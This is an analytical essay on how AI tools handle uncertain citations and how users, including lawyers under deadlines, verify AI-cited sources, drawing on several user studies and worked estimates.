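A system with low confidence in one citation can still give the rest of the answer. Refusing to answer makes sense when the user needs one particular source, such as the case that settles a point of law. It works badly for a long summary, because the chance of at least one error grows with every reference. If the system required 90% confidence that all the references were right, it would withhold even the three best references in the example above.

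Dropping only the citation keeps the rest of the summary but can hide that a claim's source is uncertain. Suppose the system has low confidence in its source for "Early surgery also shortens hospital stays". If it deletes the reference and leaves the sentence, as Westlaw's tool may have done with the overruled Missouri decision, the reader may take the claim for common knowledge. Deleting the sentence too is safer when the claim is false, but deleting uncertain claims could also remove a true warning about a side effect.

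Marking a sentence "no source found" keeps the claim, shows readers which claim to check, and lets the author decide whether it is important enough to research. However, such marks can make readers too suspicious. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

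### How users respond

In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about medical advice, and 77% said the same for legal matters. But when the researchers showed 5,151 people a sample conversation, confidence labels and percentages only slightly changed how they judged it, and the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of the medical answers whatever the label.

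People can interpret a confidence percentage differently. In interviews with eight users, some took it to be the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others how closely the answer followed its source. A figure of 85% beside a citation would be at least as ambiguous, since it could be the chance that the paper exists, that its details are correct or that it supports the claim. A statement such as "We could not confirm that this paper exists" would be clearer.

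The interviews offer some support for cautious tools. Users generally found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable. They saw high confidence in a wrong answer as a serious problem, and one said it would probably make him stop using AI. But they were reacting to imagined situations, and neither the interviews nor the experiment tested an outright refusal. It is therefore still unclear whether people would abandon a tool that often refuses to cite, though someone with a deadline plausibly would.

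If users switch to another chatbot when a tool declines to cite, much of the benefit could disappear. Suppose a tool that always cites gets 15 citations wrong in every 100. A more careful version gives 60 citations, two of them wrong, and declines the other 40 requests. If users take 20 of those 40 to another chatbot, which fabricates half its citations because these are the hard cases, they end up with 12 wrong citations in total. A refusal that offers a database search or a librarian's contact details might keep some users from switching.

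If warnings are too frequent, readers might check a few of the marked references, find nothing wrong, and soon ignore the marks. If the system marked every reference in the example with a confidence of 0.9 or less, it would mark seven of the ten, and about four of those seven would be sound. With a threshold of 0.5, it would mark only three, of which about two would be wrong.

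## What people check when time is short

Links, quoted passages and warnings about uncertain citations help only if people look at them, and people with a deadline may not. Few experiments seem to vary how much time people have and also count the citations they check. The closest one varied the time but, instead of counting checks, measured how well people wrote and judged sources. Several others recorded whether people checked, but set no time limit or gave everyone the same one.

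### Ten minutes or thirty

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to decide whether a city should accept a settlement from a company that had polluted its water. Participants had seven documents, some untrustworthy or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. The researchers also varied access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had all the documents and linked its answers to them. Afterwards, participants rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance.

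| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Source ratings correct, 10 minutes | Source ratings correct, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 | 33% | 43% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 34% | 40% |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 | 38% | 46% |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 37% | 45% |

When people had ten minutes to write an essay, those who had a chatbot from the start did better than those who got it only at the end. With thirty minutes, those who got it only at the end did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. People in a hurry therefore have a good reason to rely on a chatbot, since it improves the work they hand in.

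More time improved people's judgement of the sources in every group. But people who had the chatbot throughout did not use the extra time to go back to the documents much. With thirty minutes, they opened an average of 2.4 documents while writing, compared with 3.6 for people without a chatbot. They also judged trustworthiness correctly for 34% of the documents, compared with 44%. At both time limits, the most common use of the chatbot that this group reported was confirming facts and clearing up doubts.

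Zhi and colleagues' results can't show how many errors a person with ten minutes would miss, because they planted no false citations and never caught the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their own tests. They mention two earlier experiments on time pressure, but those measured whether people agreed with an AI system's recommendation.

### How often people open a source

Many people never open a source, even with unlimited time. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw a prepared chatbot answer to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. Four of the eight answers came with three working links each. People opened at least one link in 318 of 1,232 cases, or about 26%. 189 participants never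 opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of this gap may come from differences between those who did and those who didn't. Most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, even though the linked pages were real and mostly accurate, and some may have missed the sentence that answered the question. Across all the questions with links, people who opened one took about twice as long (2.1 minutes against 1.1).

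People may check sources more when researchers are observing them. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT and opened sources about 64% of the time. The tasks in the two studies also differed, so observation may not explain the whole gap.

Citations can make an answer more convincing even if nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no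 more than answers with one.

Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and in the random group the address often had nothing to do with the question. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). That figure overstates checking, because participants could see an address without reading the page. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. An irrelevant citation may be worse than none, since it makes readers more trusting and few of them look at it.

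All these participants were volunteers whose answers had no consequences for them. A lawyer or doctor has more at stake and might check more often, but usually has less time.

### Who checks, and what prompts them

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web for as long as they liked, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether someone checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check.

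Most people who checked ran their own search, and links from the chatbot made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages visited. Running a separate search is reasonable for a factual question, which any reliable page can answer, but it is not enough for a citation. A search may confirm that a legal rule exists without showing whether the cited case states it.

People were also poor at sensing when the chatbot was wrong. They were more likely to reject its answer if they thought the question was hard for it, and more likely to accept the answer if they felt familiar with the topic, whether or not it was right. Visiting more non-AI websites did not noticeably improve accuracy. Consulting another AI tool did, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right. Yazan and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict, so searching may work better for simpler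 questions.

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academics use chatbots for 30 minutes each on tasks from their own research, without telling them beforehand that they were interested in verification. Six put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other piece of work. This can save effort, because academics may never use much of what they find, but it also moves the checking closer to the deadline, when they have the least time for it.

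One of the academics had received inaccurate quotations from a chatbot before, so she looked one up in the source. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, decided it was correct, and did not check three other quotations. Unless the chatbot had marked the gap, the quotation she checked was false. Checking one quotation made her less careful with the other three, although it gave her little evidence that they were accurate.

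The academics usually checked when something looked odd, such as a claim that clashed with what they knew, wording that did not sound like the paper's authors, or a bold statement with no reference. These cues help people who know the subject, but a fabricated case with the ruling a lawyer hoped to find is unlikely to show any of them. Several academics also found that papers with relevant titles did not support the claim, which they could discover only by opening them.

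### Full text, passages or a model's explanation

When people have little time, software can try to make each check quicker. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this with 162 members of the public, who had no time limit. Participants judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, that AI had extracted from three popular science articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another the three passages that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third a language model's explanation of the answer.

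| What people had | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns follow from the two before them, if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones. Then

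answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3b

judgements correct = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

b = (answers accepted − judgements correct + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanations, b is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6, or about 0.59, so people caught only about 41% of the wrong answers.

This failure doesn't show in the groups' overall accuracy. Someone who accepted every answer unread would have been right 70% of the time. People with explanations accepted nearly all the right answers, which made up for the many wrong ones they also accepted. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups, and they had more trust in the AI that produced the answers.

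Irons and colleagues compare this with older research on automation, which found that people usually benefit when a machine gathers information, but become worse at noticing errors when it also recommends a decision. An explanation already includes a decision about whether the answer is right, which readers given only passages have to make themselves. The explanation may also be false, as GPT-5's explanations often were in Verma's test.

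However, the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. The model sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway, but a model with neutral instructions would probably help people catch more than 41% of the wrong answers. Still, Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with explanations that supported the chatbot's own answer. When there were no links, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised the share of people who agreed with it from 78% to 83%.

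The search for passages can also miss the one that matters. People with the full article were the most accurate on answers that combined several points, but their lead over people with passages was not statistically significant. People with passages also rejected more correct answers, perhaps because the passages did not contain enough to confirm them. An author who rejects a sound citation must spend time replacing it or lose a good source.

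Showing people in more detail where claims come from does not necessarily lead them to make more corrections. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that splits both an AI answer and its source papers into claims, then shows which claims match and which the answer leaves out. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited two AI drafts of about 300 words, one with this tool and one with ordinary links to source passages. The suggested time was about 20 minutes per draft.

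With PaperTrail, the researchers' trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they edited the draft no more than before. The similarity between the original and edited text, where 1 means no changes, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links. More than half the participants mentioned time as an obstacle. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

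Martin-Boyle and colleagues gave the same time guidance for both tools, so their results can't show whether more time would have led to more editing. PaperTrail also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and participants found it harder to use. Counting edits is a rough measure because someone who checks a sentence and finds it correct should leave it unchanged.

Three of these studies probably overstate how much people check, because they excluded some of the hastiest participants. Irons and colleagues dropped people who rarely opened the articles, passages or explanations. Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped those who spent less than ten minutes on each task without using the tools. Yazan and colleagues dropped anyone who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. These rules are a sensible way to remove people who are only there for the payment or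 not really taking part, but a lawyer rushing to meet a deadline may behave much like the people who were excluded.

### What lawyers say about their deadlines

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects explanations, mostly from court records, and several involve time pressure. A lawyer in Indiana said he had only three days to file a brief, so he asked a paralegal to draft it and did not have time to review it carefully. A lawyer in South Carolina blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. Lawyers in Michigan said they lost their internet connection shortly before a midnight deadline, while preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits. In the confusion, their usual checks missed incorrect text that AI had added to the descriptions of several cases.

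These accounts are weak evidence that deadlines cause false citations. Lawyers who face sanctions have a reason to offer a sympathetic excuse, and others in the collection blamed illness, malware or a death in the family. The collection also leaves out lawyers who met equally short deadlines without filing false citations. A lawyer's admission that nobody checked the citations is more believable than the excuse, because the admission counts against the lawyer.

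The most common excuse was having relied on someone else's work. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a freelance paralegal to help with the brief. He read and finalised the draft but did not look up the authorities it cited. A lawyer in Hawaii relied on a temporary lawyer from New York, and a lawyer in Texas relied on his law clerk. The Florida and Texas lawyers said they did not know that AI had produced any of the text. If that is true, more time might not have helped, because people have little reason to repeat research they think a colleague has already done.

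A lawyer in Louisiana said she had checked her citations with an AI-assisted Westlaw product instead of Westlaw's ordinary database. Like the people who asked the chatbot to confirm its own facts, she may have spent time on a check that was not independent enough.

The Texas lawyer now requires his staff to give him a printed copy of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. These passages are much like the ones Irons and colleagues gave their participants, except that a person chooses them. His staff, who may have more time than he does, search for the passage, and he only has to compare it with the brief.

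AI could also free up time for checking. Schwarcz and colleagues found that law students finished most of their assignments faster with AI, but did not determine whether the students spent any of the saved time reading sources.

### Ten minutes and thirty citations

Suppose a lawyer has ten minutes to check a brief with 30 citations, nine of which do not support the claims attached to them. If she works at the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured, and catches the same share of errors, the number she can expect to catch is

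errors caught = (T / t) × p × d

T is the time available, t is the time per citation, p is the share of citations that are bad, and d is the share of bad citations she recognises when she looks at them. The table rounds T/t down to whole citations and assumes the bad ones are spread evenly through the brief.

| What she uses | Citations judged | Bad ones among them | Bad ones caught | Sound ones rejected | Bad ones left in the brief |
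|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 13 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 6.1 |
| Passages | 18 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Model's explanations | 23 | 6.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 6.2 |

With explanations she looks at ten more citations than with the full text, but catches about the same number of bad ones. Even if she took just under 13 minutes to judge all 30 with explanations, she would catch 3.6 bad citations, fewer than she could catch with passages in ten minutes. For explanations to match passages within ten minutes, they would have to help her recognise a little over 60% of the bad citations she saw, instead of 41%.

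The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the numbers. The participants judged simple facts from short articles written for the public, and the speeds cover only their correct judgements. Court opinions and medical papers take longer to read. The people who checked HalluHard's claims against sources needed about five minutes for each, which would leave time for only two citations. A doctor with two minutes between patients could judge two to four citations at the faster speeds, and none at five minutes each.

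The lawyer also has to decide which citations to check. Checking all 30 would leave 20 seconds for each, less than people needed with any of the three aids. That may be enough to see whether a link opens a case with the right name, so she might catch fabricated citations. But she would have little chance of noticing that a real case does not support the claim.

She could instead check 18 citations chosen at random, with passages, and would again catch 4.4 bad ones on average. This is safer than working from the top until time runs out, because errors may cluster towards the end, as they did in the longer lists that Di Febo and colleagues requested. A small sample is also a quick way to judge a whole draft. Checking five citations with passages takes less than three minutes, and if nine of the 30 are bad, there is an 86% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If she recognises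 it, she can send the draft back to whoever wrote it. But a spot check will usually miss a lone bad citation, so sampling suits a supervisor deciding whether to trust a draft better than a lawyer who has to vouch for every citation in it.

Checking the riskiest citations first can do better than either, if she can identify them. Suppose she picks out 12 that look doubtful, and they include six of the nine bad ones. If she checks those 12 with passages and then six of the others at random, she catches about 5.6 bad citations on average. If the 12 include only two bad ones, she catches about 3.5, fewer than with a random sample.

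The people Yazan and colleagues tested were not good at this kind of guess, so instinct is a doubtful guide to which citations to check first. It is more reasonable to start with obscure cases and recent papers, because models get these wrong more often when they cite from memory. A citation checker's flags could also help set the order, although many may be false alarms.

Risk also depends on what happens if a citation is wrong. The lawyer may not know which citations are false, but she should know which ones her argument depends on. If there are three, reading them in full would take about two minutes and 20 seconds at the speed in the experiment, leaving time to check 14 others with passages. She would expect to catch about four bad citations, slightly fewer than with passages alone, but she would have read the three cases that could lose her the appeal.
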